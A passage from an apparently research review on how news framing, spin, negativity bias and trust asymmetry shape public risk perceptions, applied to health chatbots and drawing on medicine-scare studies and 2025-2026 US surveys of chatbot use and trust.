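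Among the 41 trials with news coverage, 17 had spin in the abstract, and the press release and news item repeated it in 16 of those cases. For the other 24 trials, three press releases introduced spin that then appeared in the news. These 19 cases account for nearly all of the 21 news items with spin. Spin was equally common in press releases by press officers and by other writers. It was more common for small trials, but when the researchers considered several factors together, only spin in the abstract predicted spin in the press release. A press release was 5.6 times as likely to contain spin if the abstract did.

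Most of the press releases already left out harms. Only 24 of the 70 mentioned safety, 14 gave figures for it, and 10 mentioned the study's limitations. A reporter who relied on the press releases alone could therefore have reported side-effect rates for only one trial in five.

Spin in a news story doesn't always mislead readers about the treatment. Pairs of assessors decided whether patients should receive each treatment from the news items alone, while other pairs decided from the full papers. Those who read the news reached a more favourable verdict for ten of the 41 trials, although about twice as many news items contained spin. The assessors were used to evaluating trials, so ordinary readers might have done worse. Identifying spin also requires judgement, and the two coders who looked for it agreed only moderately (0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

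Boutron and colleagues cite work by Sumner and colleagues, who in 2014 linked exaggeration in health news to exaggeration in university press releases. Two years later, in a larger analysis of 534 press releases, Sumner and colleagues concluded that the press release was the main source of spin. In the 70 trials, by contrast, most of the spin was already in the abstract. In both cases, it was present before a journalist wrote anything. Boutron and colleagues also describe a comparison of genetics papers with newspaper stories about them. The newspapers reported the results accurately, but both the papers and the stories overemphasised benefits and underemphasised risks.

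A news story can therefore be faithful to its source and still mislead. Suppose researchers test a chatbot on tidy exam questions and conclude in their abstract that it is ready to advise patients. A journalist who summarises the abstract accurately will repeat the exaggeration, and a fact-checker who compares the two will find nothing wrong. To notice the missing harms, the fact-checker needs other evidence, such as tests with real patients or a list of known failures. The upbeat press releases in Zhou and colleagues' collection may contain this kind of spin, but a tone score can't show whether they do.

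### Favourable and unfavourable stories about AI

Experiments on AI itself have mostly measured support, trust and expected benefits. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT. Some read a single sentence about AI making people safer and solving the world's problems, some read one about its dangers, including the end of humanity, and others read both or neither. Participants then said whether they supported developing AI, funding research on it or banning it.

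The favourable and unfavourable sentences differed significantly in their effect on support, but the difference was small (d = 0.17). Neither changed support significantly compared with reading no such sentence. Pictures made no difference by themselves but did when combined with the sentences. Support was highest when the favourable sentence appeared with images of the voice assistants Alexa and Siri, and lowest when the unfavourable one appeared with killer machines from films. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because in 2020 few people had talked to anything like a modern chatbot.

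Longer texts have had clearer effects. In May 2024, about 3,000 Americans took part in a survey experiment with mock news articles of just over 400 words. One article described how AI would improve health care, jobs, public safety and education, another described harms in the same areas, and a control group read only a definition of AI. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans short texts about AI's effects on the environment. The favourable text emphasised energy savings, especially in buildings, and the unfavourable one emphasised AI's electricity use. A control group read neither.

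The table shows how far each text moved the average answer away from the control group's.

| Experiment | Outcome and scale | Favourable text | Unfavourable text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bingaman and colleagues | Support for AI (0 to 4) | +0.09 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Mock news articles, 2024 | AI's expected effect on jobs, health care and other areas (1 to 7) | +0.40 | −0.80 |
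| Mock news articles, 2024 | Whether benefits outweigh risks (1 to 7) | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Brodeur and colleagues | AI's expected effect on the environment (−100 to 100) | +20.5 | −29.4 |

None of these outcomes measures perceived risk. The question about whether benefits outweigh risks comes closest, but people can change their answer without revising their view of the risks. A reader who learns that AI may improve diagnosis may reasonably conclude that the balance has improved while thinking AI just as dangerous as before. To show that the favourable article lowered perceived risk, the researchers would have had to ask about risk separately.

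The environmental experiment provides some evidence that approval of one kind of AI extends to others. People who read about energy savings became more willing to buy a subscription to an AI chatbot, although a chatbot has no effect on their building's heating. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that people may group very different technologies together as "AI". If so, a story about software that finds tumours on scans could lead people to view a chatbot that discusses symptoms more favourably.

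The subscription result needs some caution because it was one of many secondary outcomes, and with so many, one is fairly likely to reach significance by chance. The favourable text did not significantly change what people expected AI to do to their own lives, their work or humanity, nor did it raise their general intention to use AI. Whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist also made little difference, which is a small reason to think that in news about health chatbots, the content of a claim matters more than who delivers it.

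### An article about a medical chatbot

*Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) tested a story much closer to the coverage of LLMs in health. In August 2025, 862 people in Germany read a short article about a study in which a chatbot gave better answers to patients' questions than doctors did. Some versions emphasised progress and presented the chatbot as a useful support, while others emphasised uncertainty, possible harm and the problem of accountability. The versions also differed in whether they described the chatbot with human-like words about warmth and empathy, machine-like words about precision and objectivity, or neither.

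The main result was that trust in AI was 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale after the progress version. Perceived usefulness (0.35) and intention to use such a system (0.34) also rose, but these gains are less certain because they were no longer significant after a correction for testing several outcomes. The credibility of the information did not change significantly.

The 0.43 applies only to articles with neither human-like nor machine-like words, because of how the statistical model compares the groups. For the other articles, the effect comes from adding the model's other coefficients. The progress version raised trust by 0.43 − 0.40 = 0.03 points with human-like wording and changed it by 0.43 − 0.48 = −0.05 points with machine-like wording, so the advantage of the progress frame practically disappeared in both cases. The evidence is firmer for the machine-like articles, since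 the result for the human-like ones was not significant after the correction. Silva Luna and colleagues suggest that describing the chatbot in either way reassured people who read the risk version but added little for those who read the progress version.

The experiment had no neutral version, so we can't tell whether emphasising progress raised trust or emphasising risk lowered it. If the risk version caused the whole difference, a favourable article would leave readers no more trusting than a neutral one, and the experiment would mainly show how mentioning harms affects trust.

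The result is also hard to explain with the affect heuristic. Silva Luna and colleagues measured fear and hope, and neither explained why readers of the progress version trusted AI more. A general liking for the chatbot, which is different from hope, might still explain it. But readers may also have reasoned from the text. The progress version described the chatbot's supportive role and included little about uncertainty or accountability, so it gave readers better grounds for trust than the other version did.

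Greater trust in a technology does not always mean lower perceived risk. Readers may trust a chatbot more because they expect fewer mistakes or less harm from a wrong answer, which both involve lower perceived risk, or because they are confident that they would notice the mistakes. Someone may also come to trust AI to explain things and still consider it dangerous to ask it about the dose of a medicine.

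In a second experiment, Silva Luna and colleagues had 868 people read an article emphasising either progress or risk and then use a chatbot. The emphasis had no significant direct effect on how much people trusted the chatbot, how useful they found it or whether they intended to use one. The progress version lowered fear, and lower fear went with slightly more trust, but this indirect effect was only about 0.05 points on the seven-point scale.

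The article was about AI and labour shortages, while the conversation with the chatbot was about brain–computer interfaces, devices that link the brain to a machine. Participants had little reason to apply one to the other, so the study does not show that experience with a chatbot overrides what people have read. By contrast, if someone reads that a chatbot answers medical questions better than doctors and then asks it about a rash, the article bears directly on what they are doing. Unless the answer is obviously wrong, they may have no way to check whether the praise was deserved.

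## Why good and bad news about a risk carry unequal weight

In the 2024 experiment with mock news articles about AI, the article on harms changed readers' expectations twice as much as the article on benefits. Psychologists use the term "negativity bias" for the tendency of bad news to carry more weight than equally informative good news. The experiment can't establish such a bias, because the harms may have been more serious than the benefits, or less familiar to readers.

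Researchers have used the idea that bad news carries more weight than good news to support several independent claims. One is that health advice works better when it mentions what people stand to lose. Another is that people trust evidence of danger more than evidence of safety. Bad news may also survive better as people pass it on.

### Gain and loss wording in health advice

A leaflet can tell readers that sunscreen will help keep their skin healthy, or that going without it will put their skin at risk. The first message is gain-framed because it describes the benefits of following a recommendation, and the second is loss-framed because it describes the disadvantages of ignoring it. The two aren't strictly equivalent, since one is about using sunscreen and the other is about not using it, but researchers often treat the contrast as equivalence framing.

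In 1997 Alexander Rothman and Peter Salovey predicted when gain wording and loss wording would each work better. They built on Tversky and Kahneman's finding that people avoid gambles when they think about gains and accept them when they think about losses. A test that detects disease, such as a mammogram, is a gamble because it may bring bad news, so loss wording should persuade more people to have one. Using sunscreen can't reveal bad news, so gain wording should work better for prevention. The "risk" in this theory is the risk of finding out you are ill, which is different from how dangerous people think the illness is.

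The differences were very small. O'Keefe and Jensen's meta-analysis of prevention messages covered 93 studies with 21,656 participants. Gain wording was more persuasive, as predicted, but the correlation was only 0.03. If about half of all readers follow a leaflet's advice, that means 51.5% follow it with gain wording and 48.5% with loss wording. Even this advantage seemed to come from messages about dental hygiene, and there was no significant difference for safer sex, skin cancer or diet. *The relative persuasiveness of gain- and loss-framed messages for promoting vaccination* (2012) pooled 32 comparisons with 11,814 participants and also found no significant difference.

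Gallagher and Updegraff reached a more favourable conclusion from 94 published studies. According to *Concrete Messages Increase Healthy Eating Preferences*, they found gain wording worked better for exercise, giving up smoking and preventing skin cancer. The effects were larger when researchers measured behaviour rather than attitudes or intentions, which may explain why this meta-analysis and O'Keefe and Jensen's disagree about skin cancer. The other half of the prediction has less support. *Effect of persuasive messages on National Health Service Organ Donor Registrations* (2018) cites a meta-analysis that found little evidence for loss wording in messages about detection, unless people saw the behaviour as very risky.

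A 2011 review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, was also inconclusive. *Overview of Systematic Reviews Exploring Complex Risk Communication* (Cikalo, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2014) reports that the review found inconsistent effects of gain and loss wording on perception, persuasion and behaviour. The review also found signs that researchers had been more likely to publish results on behaviour when loss wording did better. People seemed to think a treatment was more effective when it was described in positive terms, such as the chance of survival. The average difference was 0.36 standard deviations, but the confidence interval ran from −0.13 to 0.85, so there may be no effect.

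In a reply to O'Keefe and Jensen, Latimer, Salovey and Rothman (2007) defended research on message framing. According to a summary by The Communication Initiative, they compared framing with a multimillion-dollar campaign to promote physical activity among children, which had correlations of 0.06 to 0.12 after two years. These were the largest effects on record for such a campaign. Small effects can matter across a large audience, and rewording a leaflet costs almost nothing. But it is still unclear which wording health agencies should choose. *Optimising the European Code Against Cancer, 5th edition* (2026) describes the overall picture as uncertain, although it cites meta-analyses that favour gain wording for prevention.

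Telling people more about a danger seems to matter more than whether a message is worded as a gain or a loss. Cikalo and colleagues cite a 2014 review by Sheeran in which messages that made people more aware of a threat strengthened intentions by 0.31 standard deviations and changed behaviour by 0.23. O'Keefe and Jensen's correlation of 0.03 for gain or loss wording is equivalent to about 0.06 standard deviations. The gap is wide, but the comparison is rough because the reviews covered different messages and Cikalo and colleagues rated Sheeran's review as poor in quality.

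Rothman and Salovey's theory gives no clear prediction about how best to word advice to check a chatbot's answers about medicines with a pharmacist, because checking can either prevent someone from taking the wrong dose or reveal that they have been taking it for a month. The meta-analyses suggest that the choice of wording would make little difference.

### Trust in evidence of danger

Wording may affect whether people believe a statement. Pacific Standard's *Sad But True* describes three tests by the researcher Hilbig. In one, half the participants read that 80% of German marriages last ten years or longer, and the others read that 20% of couples divorce within a decade. People judged the negative version more truthful, although the two are nearly equivalent (they differ slightly because a marriage can also end when a spouse dies). Later researchers failed to reproduce the effect with the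 standard statements, but they found it after lowering the percentages in the negative statements below what people expected, so prior expectations seem to matter.

In 1993 the psychologist Paul Slovic made a more influential claim, that trust in the people who manage a risk is much easier to destroy than to create. He called this trust asymmetry. He and his colleagues gave people 45 statements about a nuclear power plant, such as that it kept good records or that it kept poor ones, and asked how each would affect their trust in the managers. In a reanalysis reported by Eiser and White (2006) in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, the negative statements lowered trust by an average of 4.73 points on a scale from −7 to 7, while the positive ones raised it by 3.07.

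Part of that gap may reflect the choice of statements. One of the negative statements was that employees were drunk on the job, and it's hard to think of equally striking good news about a power plant. Slovic pointed out that bad news usually concerns a definite event, such as an accident or a lie, while good news is harder to count. For example, it's unclear how many positive events there are in a day of safe operation.

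Bad news can also deserve more weight because it is rarer. Suppose that half of the companies making health chatbots test them carefully and half don't. Each year, 5% of the careful companies and 30% of the careless ones have a scandal over dangerous advice. Before any news, the probability that a particular company is careful is 50%. After a scandal, it falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.30), or about 14%. After a year without one, it rises only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.70), or about 58%. It would take six quiet years to make up for one scandal. Someone who reasons this way shows trust asymmetry without any bias, because a scandal is more informative than a quiet year.

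The same problem arises with trust in scientific studies. In *Better Negative than Positive?*, Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2001) found in one experiment that people trusted research more when it indicated a health risk than when it indicated little risk, however credible the source was. In another, confidence rose with the size of the reported risk. In a third, people were more confident in animal tests that found a food additive harmful than in tests that found it harmless. This may partly be good judgement, since harm to mice is a reason to worry about people, and an additive that doesn't harm mice may still harm people.

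In *Trust in Risky Messages*, White, Pahl and colleagues (2003) tried to separate the effect of whether a message reported a risk from the effect of how definite it was. Among 235 people who read messages about food additives, those told of a risk trusted the message more than those who were reassured, even after the researchers accounted for definiteness. But only people who already disliked additives distrusted the reassuring messages. In a second experiment, 252 people read about a vitamin, which most people view favourably. They had more confidence in messages that fitted their existing attitudes, and the reassuring messages changed perceived risk more than the alarming ones did.

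These results point to confirmatory bias, the tendency to accept information that agrees with what one already believes. Most people in Slovic's study probably disliked nuclear power, so the negative statements had the advantage of matching their existing views as well as being negative. Eiser and White describe an experiment that tested this by attributing the same six positive and six negative events to either the nuclear or the pharmaceutical industry. Bad news affected trust in the nuclear industry more than good news did, but good news had the greater effect for the pharmaceutical industry, which participants viewed less negatively.

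Existing attitudes can withstand even very bad news. Eiser and two colleagues surveyed people about nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl accident in 1986 and again afterwards. Opposition had grown modestly, including to an existing plant about 16 kilometres away, but people's earlier attitudes were still a good predictor of their later ones.

Prior attitudes don't explain the whole asymmetry. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. People with clear views for or against it interpreted events to fit those views, but among those with intermediate attitudes, negative events still affected trust more than positive ones. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports evidence from two surveys that both the type of news and people's initial trust matter. Conchie and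 Burns (2008), in *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organisations*, found a result consistent with trust asymmetry among 393 student nurses given information about risks at work. For health chatbots, negativity bias may be strongest among undecided people, while enthusiasts may dismiss a negative report as an exception.

The kind of information also affects trust. Eiser and White report that researchers sorted Slovic's statements into single events, such as an accident, and general policies, such as careful staff training. They then ran a smaller study to compare the two. The table shows the average change in trust, on a scale from −7 to 7 in Slovic's study and from −3 to 3 in the smaller one.

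| Study and type of information | Trust lost after bad news | Trust gained after good news |
|---|---|---|
| Slovic's statements, single events | 5.10 | 2.50 |
| Slovic's statements, general policies | 4.35 | 3.64 |
| Smaller study, single events | 1.55 | 0.83 |
| Smaller study, general policies | 1.68 | 1.69 |

In both studies, bad news about single events had about twice the effect of good news. For policies, the gap was much smaller in Slovic's data and absent in the later study. Favourable stories about health chatbots usually describe single events, such as a correct diagnosis, which seem to be the least effective kind of good news. An account of how a company tests its chatbot before release might build more trust, though neither study involved chatbots.

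Good news can also weaken an earlier warning. FoodNavigator's *Conflicting information can compromise official health advice* (2014) describes an experiment in which 803 adults from eight EU countries read a food safety agency's message about the risks of red meat. Half then read a newer message from the same agency confirming the first, and the others read one that described the benefits of red meat and advised them to eat more. People found the original warning less credible when the newer message seemed to contradict it. Someone who reads about a chatbot's errors and later sees an enthusiastic report about the same chatbot may likewise doubt the first story, even if both are accurate.

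Older people often prefer positive information and avoid or ignore negative information, according to the psychologist Tom Hess, quoted in a North Carolina State University release about a study of older adults. The study found them more willing to engage with bad news about health when they felt positive about their own health. Many people with complicated prescriptions are old, so some of those who most need a warning about chatbots and medicines may skip it.

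Trust can also recover faster than Slovic's account suggests. In Eurobarometer surveys, the EU's opinion polls, British trust in those who manage the risks of biotechnology fell between 1996 and 1999, after a series of bad news stories, then rose sharply by 2002. Many things changed in those years, so the surveys don't refute trust asymmetry, but they count against the idea that trust always takes much longer to rebuild than to lose.

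### What happens to a message as people retell it

People who never saw the original coverage may hear about it from someone else. Aarøe and Petersen found that personal stories survive one retelling better than thematic passages. Other researchers have tested whether good and bad news survive equally well in longer chains, where each person passes on what they heard from the previous person.

*The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) describes an experiment with 15 chains of participants, most with about ten people. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles that presented different views of triclosan, a widely used but controversial antibacterial agent. That person then discussed triclosan with the second person, who discussed it with the third, and so on. The discussions had no script or time limit.

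Most of the information soon disappeared. In a typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces of information, 13 of which reached the second conversation. Only three reached the end, all distorted. People also added seven pieces of their own, two of which lasted to the end. The chains also ended on different topics, with one mostly about breastfeeding and another about Greenpeace protests.

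Positive statements disappeared faster than negative ones. Moussaïd and colleagues fitted curves to the counts, in which the share of statements left at position *p* was about *p*<sup>−0.96</sup> for positive statements and *p*<sup>−0.62</sup> for negative ones. On these curves, about 11% of the positive statements and 24% of the negative ones remain at the tenth position, so a message that began with equal numbers of each would by then be about 69% negative.

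This looks like negativity bias, but prior attitudes offer another explanation. Almost none of the participants had heard of triclosan before the experiment, so Moussaïd and colleagues asked how dangerous they considered chemicals in food and cosmetics. The average answer was about 0.65 on a scale from 0 (not dangerous at all) to 1 (extremely dangerous), so many people were suspicious from the start. Those who ended up seeing triclosan as riskier tended to drop more of the positive statements, while some of the others made the message more reassuring than the one they had heard. People's views correlated weakly (0.25) with how they changed the message, so those views can explain only a small part of the pattern.

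Listeners were influenced more by the overall balance of a message than by its details. Moussaïd and colleagues describe this with a simple equation:

new perceived risk = old perceived risk + *s* × (negative share of the message − old perceived risk)

The estimated value of *s* was 0.45, so people moved a little less than halfway towards the message. Someone who started at 0.2 and heard a message that was 80% negative would move to 0.2 + 0.45 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.47.

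The researchers then used this equation to simulate longer chains. In groups of like-minded people, a neutral message gradually changed to match what the group already believed, becoming alarming in worried groups and reassuring in confident ones. On an online forum for chatbot enthusiasts, retelling might therefore remove the harms from a balanced article, the opposite of what we would expect from a general negativity bias.

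More alarming messages also don't prove that people became more alarmed. The line that Moussaïd and colleagues fitted to their data includes a constant of −0.14, which the simplified equation leaves out. Someone who heard a message that matched their earlier view would, on average, rate triclosan 0.14 points lower than they had rated chemicals in general. Because participants rated chemicals in general before the conversation and triclosan after it, the experiment can't show how much retelling changed anyone's view of triclosan.

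Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, asked the same question about the same subject before and after each exchange. They put 154 people, mostly in their early twenties, into 14 chains and had them write messages instead of talking. Half the chains dealt with nuclear energy and half with food additives. The first person in each chain read four documents, totalling about 1,500 words, with equal numbers of positive and negative statements.

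Perceived risk rose by an average of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by about the same amount for nuclear energy and food additives. Across all positions in the chains, 74% of evaluative statements about nuclear energy were negative, compared with 65% for food additives. The negative share grew significantly along the nuclear chains but not along the food additive chains. Jagiello and Hills conclude that people amplify a risk more when it inspires dread, as fatal, catastrophic and uncontrollable dangers do.

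That conclusion goes further than their results. When they tested directly whether the negative share grew faster in the nuclear chains, they found no significant difference. A significant increase in one group and a non-significant one in another don't show that the groups differ, especially with only seven chains in each. Equal numbers of positive and negative statements also don't guarantee a balanced text. The nuclear documents described the Chernobyl disaster and a 70% higher risk of thyroid cancer for some girls near Fukushima, and few positive statements about electricity or tax revenue are as memorable.

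Jagiello and Hills also tested whether giving people the original documents again would restore the balance. They split each chain at the sixth position, where one person read only the fifth person's message and another also read the four documents. With the documents, 20% of statements in the next message were distorted, compared with 61% without them, and the message added more new information. But the documents did not significantly reduce the negative share, which in the nuclear chains was still higher than in the first person's message. The experiment had so few chains that it could have missed a moderate improvement, but it shows that people can get more facts right and still pass on a lopsided selection.

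People who already knew more about the subject changed their opinions less after a negative message. Jagiello and Hills interpret this as protection against exaggerated fears. The same resistance could also make people slow to accept a justified warning, because someone who knows a lot about a technology may have learned most of it from its supporters.

### Medicine scares

Field studies of medicines can show whether bad news changes what people do when their own health is at stake. One of the best-documented cases concerns statins, which lower cholesterol and reduce the risk of heart attacks and strokes. In October 2013, two articles in the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, criticised the use of statins, and one suggested that side effects might outweigh the benefits for people at low or intermediate risk. Media coverage grew until March 2014, when most national UK outlets reported on the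 dispute.

Matthews, Herrett and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of statin related media coverage on use of statins*, examined records from general practices covering about 6.9% of the UK population. They compared statin use before and after the coverage, allowing for existing trends. They counted a patient as having stopped taking statins if no new prescription followed within 28 days of the last one running out.

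| Outcome after the coverage | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Stopping, no previous cardiovascular disease | 1.11 (1.05 to 1.18) |
| Stopping, previous cardiovascular disease | 1.12 (1.04 to 1.21) |
| Starting, high risk of cardiovascular disease | 0.99 (0.87 to 1.13) |
| Starting, after a first cardiovascular event | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |
| Having a risk score on record | 0.85 (0.78 to 0.93) |

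An odds ratio of 1 means no change. Among patients without previous cardiovascular disease, about 8% of prescriptions that ran out were not renewed on time, and an odds ratio of 1.11 would raise that to just under 9%. The increase is small for each prescription, but millions of people take statins. Matthews and colleagues estimate that about 219,000 more patients than expected stopped taking them in the following six months. The rate of stopping then returned to normal.

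The coverage affected some patients more than others. Older patients were more likely to stop taking statins, as were those who had taken them for longer, perhaps because the original reason for taking them no longer felt urgent. Newly eligible patients were as likely to start as before. But doctors recorded fewer risk scores, so some people who would have qualified for a statin may not have been counted. It is also unclear from the records whether the patients or their doctors made the decision.

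Matthews and colleagues ran two checks for other causes of the change. Prescriptions for glaucoma drugs, which patients also take for years as a preventive measure, showed no similar change. Statin prescriptions showed none either when the researchers analysed the data as if the coverage had happened a year earlier. Another event that affected only statins could still be responsible, but media coverage is a plausible explanation, particularly as studies in other countries found similar patterns. In Australia, 28.8% more people than expected stopped taking statins in the week that the television programme *Catalyst* criticised them. In Denmark, new patients were less likely to collect a second prescription when there had been more negative stories about statins.

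Some of the British coverage was reassuring, such as a March 2014 *Daily Mail* headline reporting a study's claim that statins do *not* have major side effects. Even reassuring articles may cause concern. Sandman and colleagues (1993) describe Mazur's argument that more technical information about a disputed risk makes audiences more worried, even when experts find it reassuring, because any mention of a problem can make it seem more likely. The statin records can't test this, since the alarming and reassuring stories appeared together.

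News can also change what people notice about a medicine. After the makers of Eltroxin, a thyroid drug, changed its formula, New Zealand media reported on adverse effects. Reports to the national monitoring database then increased, especially for the symptoms mentioned on television. Some patients may have recognised a real side effect for the first time, while others may have blamed the drug for an ordinary headache. If stories about harmful chatbot advice lead users to report more errors, the number of reports will be a poor measure of whether chatbots have become less reliable.

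The dispute over antidepressants shows how hard it can be to tell whether a warning did more harm than good. In October 2004 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required a black box warning, its strongest type, about antidepressants for people under 18. *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians* (2020) quotes the result behind the decision. In short trials, young people on antidepressants were 1.95 times as likely to show suicidal thoughts or behaviour as those on a placebo (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.98). In 2007 the FDA extended the warning to adults under 25.

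Critics argued that the warning frightened doctors and families away from effective treatment and so led to more suicides. The best-known study, by Gibbons and colleagues, linked a 22% fall in prescriptions of one class of antidepressants to a rise in youth suicide. It was an ecological study, which compares totals for whole populations. It could show that suicides rose while prescriptions fell, but not that the young people who died had gone without a drug they would otherwise have taken.

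According to the Australian paper, the critics' conclusion is incorrect. Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry (2020) also defend the warning in *Duty to Warn*, arguing that one study that found no increased risk among young people taking fluoxetine, a common antidepressant, probably used an invalid measure of suicidal thoughts and behaviour. A fall in prescriptions after the warning may have been a reasonable response to new evidence if they are right, but it was an overreaction with fatal results if the critics are right. The size of the fall can't show which side is right, because both expect the warning to reduce prescriptions.

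Warnings can also affect people they were not meant for. *Impact of class-level labelling change on prescriptions of antidepressants for adolescents* (2020) notes that earlier studies found that prescribing changed for groups the warnings did not target. A warning about relying on a chatbot during a mental health crisis could similarly discourage people from asking one to explain a hospital letter, although the risks are very different.

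None of these cases shows that bad news has more effect than good news. To test that, researchers would need to compare how many people stopped a treatment after bad news with how many started one after a favourable story with as much evidence and publicity behind it. Favourable or sympathetic coverage can also change behaviour. Matthews and colleagues cite Australian data suggesting that the number of eligible women booking their first screening doubled for six weeks after news of the singer Kylie Minogue's breast cancer.

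### How much favourable coverage one harm can outweigh

In Slovic's data, a bad event lowered trust by 5.10 points and a good one raised it by 2.50, which suggests that roughly two good events would cancel out one bad one. In Wass and colleagues' collection of posts about health AI from 2023, positive posts outnumbered negative ones by almost seven to one. If each post had the same effect as one of Slovic's events, the positive posts would easily outweigh the negative ones.

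Retelling could narrow the gap because, on the curves from the triclosan experiment, a negative statement is about 2.2 times as likely as a positive one to survive to the tenth position. Multiplying this by the two-to-one ratio gives a negative post about 4.5 times the weight of a positive one, which is still less than seven. The calculation combines figures about nuclear power and triclosan and assumes that people simply add up what they read, so the exact result means little. But it suggests that measured negativity bias alone may be too weak to outweigh overwhelmingly favourable coverage.

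A few reports of serious harm could still affect perceived risk more than favourable coverage does, mainly because far more people hear about them. A death linked to a chatbot may be national news for days, while most enthusiastic posts reach only a few people. To test this, researchers would need to record how many people saw each item and what they later remembered of it.

A correction that relies on such cases can overshoot, pushing perceived risk from below the measured level to well above it. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 8 answers out of 100, and readers of favourable coverage guess 3. A correction that focuses on a patient's death might raise their guess to 25. They would then be wrong by 17 instead of 5, although every word of the correction was true. Researchers who only checked whether perceived risk had risen would count this as a success.

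Overestimating a risk can do lasting harm even if the fear soon fades. The rate at which British patients stopped taking statins returned to normal after six months, but those who had stopped did not necessarily start again. Drawing on earlier research, Matthews and colleagues assumed that 66% would restart within a year, and estimated at least 2,173 additional heart attacks, strokes and other cardiovascular events over ten years, or 6,372 if nobody restarted. They did not subtract any benefits of stopping, such as relief from side effects, so the net harm may be smaller. People who give up a useful chatbot after one frightening report may also stay away for a long time, and they will have fewer chances to notice if it becomes more reliable.

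## Whether framing research predicts beliefs about LLM health tools

Framing research leads to three different predictions about how favourable, episodic coverage of health chatbots has affected public opinion.

The affect heuristic and the trials of spin suggest that favourable stories about chatbots would make people feel better about them and see less risk. People who see the most favourable coverage should then worry least.

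Exemplification theory and negativity bias suggest that perceived risk should rise even while most coverage stays favourable, because a few memorable reports of deaths should affect people more than many pleasant anecdotes. It should rise most for emotional support, the use that the most alarming stories describe.

Iyengar's theory suggests that stories about single users lead people to misplace blame. Such stories would leave perceived risk roughly unchanged but draw attention away from developers and regulators, so fewer people would want new rules.

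Surveys from 2025 and 2026 allow a rough test of what framing research predicts about reassurance and alarm, but they contain almost no data on public demand for rules. Nearly all the surveys come from the United States.

### Use has grown faster than trust

More Americans use AI for health information and advice than did two years ago. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, asked 2,480 adults in May 2026 how often they used AI tools or chatbots for this purpose. The share who did so at least once a month rose from 17% in June 2024 to 29%, while the share who never did so fell from 63% to 41%.

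Estimates of how many people use AI for health information depend heavily on the question. Pew Research Center's *Users of social media and AI chatbots for health information* (2026) reports that 22% of adults got health information from chatbots at least sometimes in October 2025. Another Pew report, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), found in June 2026 that 34% used them for at least one of eight listed reasons, such as understanding lab results. In a Harris poll from early 2026, described in Merck Manuals' *More Than 3 in 5 Americans Use AI Tools for Medical Information* (2026), the figure was 62% (1,285 of 2,057 adults). A list of examples can remind people of uses they would otherwise forget, and people who join online polls may use AI more than others do. KFF's trend is more informative than any comparison between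 organisations because KFF repeated its own question.

Measures of trust differ just as much. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,653 adults in April 2025. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, reports a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults. KFF asked 1,343 adults about trust in a separate poll in early 2026.

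| Survey | Who answered | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg, April 2025 | People who look for health information online | Reliability of AI-generated health information | 8% very reliable, 55% somewhat reliable |
| Pew, October 2025 | People who get health information from chatbots | Accuracy of that information | 18% highly accurate, 23% not too or not at all accurate |
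| Gallup, October to December 2025 | People who used AI for health in the past 30 days | Trust in its accuracy | 33% trust it (4% strongly), 33% neither, 34% distrust it |
| KFF, February to March 2026 | People who used AI for physical health in the past year | Trust in AI to provide reliable health information | 69% a great deal or a fair amount |
| KFF, February to March 2026 | People who had not used it for physical health | The same | 18% a great deal or a fair amount |
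| Pew, June 2026 | People who use chatbots for health | Helpfulness of the information | 47% extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful |

KFF and Gallup offered respondents different answers, so KFF's 69% and Gallup's 33% don't necessarily conflict. West Health-Gallup's *Trust in accuracy of AI-generated health information* includes a neutral option, "neither trust nor distrust", which a third of recent users chose. KFF's figure includes everyone who trusted AI "a fair amount", and many of Gallup's neutral users might have chosen that answer if offered it. A journalist could accurately report either that most users trust AI about health or that only 4% trust it strongly.

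Trust in chatbots for health information has barely changed. In June 2024, KFF found that 29% of adults trusted chatbots to provide reliable health information. Health Populi's *Consumers Using AI for Health Especially Motivated When People Lack Access* (2026), which draws on KFF's later poll, reports that about a third did by early 2026. That poll has a margin of error of three percentage points, so trust may not have risen, while monthly use grew by 12 points. People's confidence in their own judgement seems to have grown more. The share who were confident that they could tell true from false information from a chatbot rose from 42% in 2024 to 56% in May 2026, although KFF had narrowed the question to health information by then.

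Opinions of AI in medicine and society have, if anything, worsened. CIDRAP's *Polls show most Americans still prefer providers to AI for health advice* reports an Ohio State University poll in which 42% of adults were open to AI as part of their care, down from 52% in 2024. HealthDay's *Americans May Be Losing Trust for AI in Health Care* (2026) reports that the share who believed AI could make health care more efficient also fell, from 64% to 55%. Other Pew results from 2026 show pessimism alongside growing use. Guskin and Schreier's *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) reports that 49% of adults had used a chatbot for any purpose, up from 33% in 2024. Yet according to Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026), only 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years, while 40% expected a negative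 one. People who are pessimistic about AI's effect on society may still trust a chatbot's health advice.

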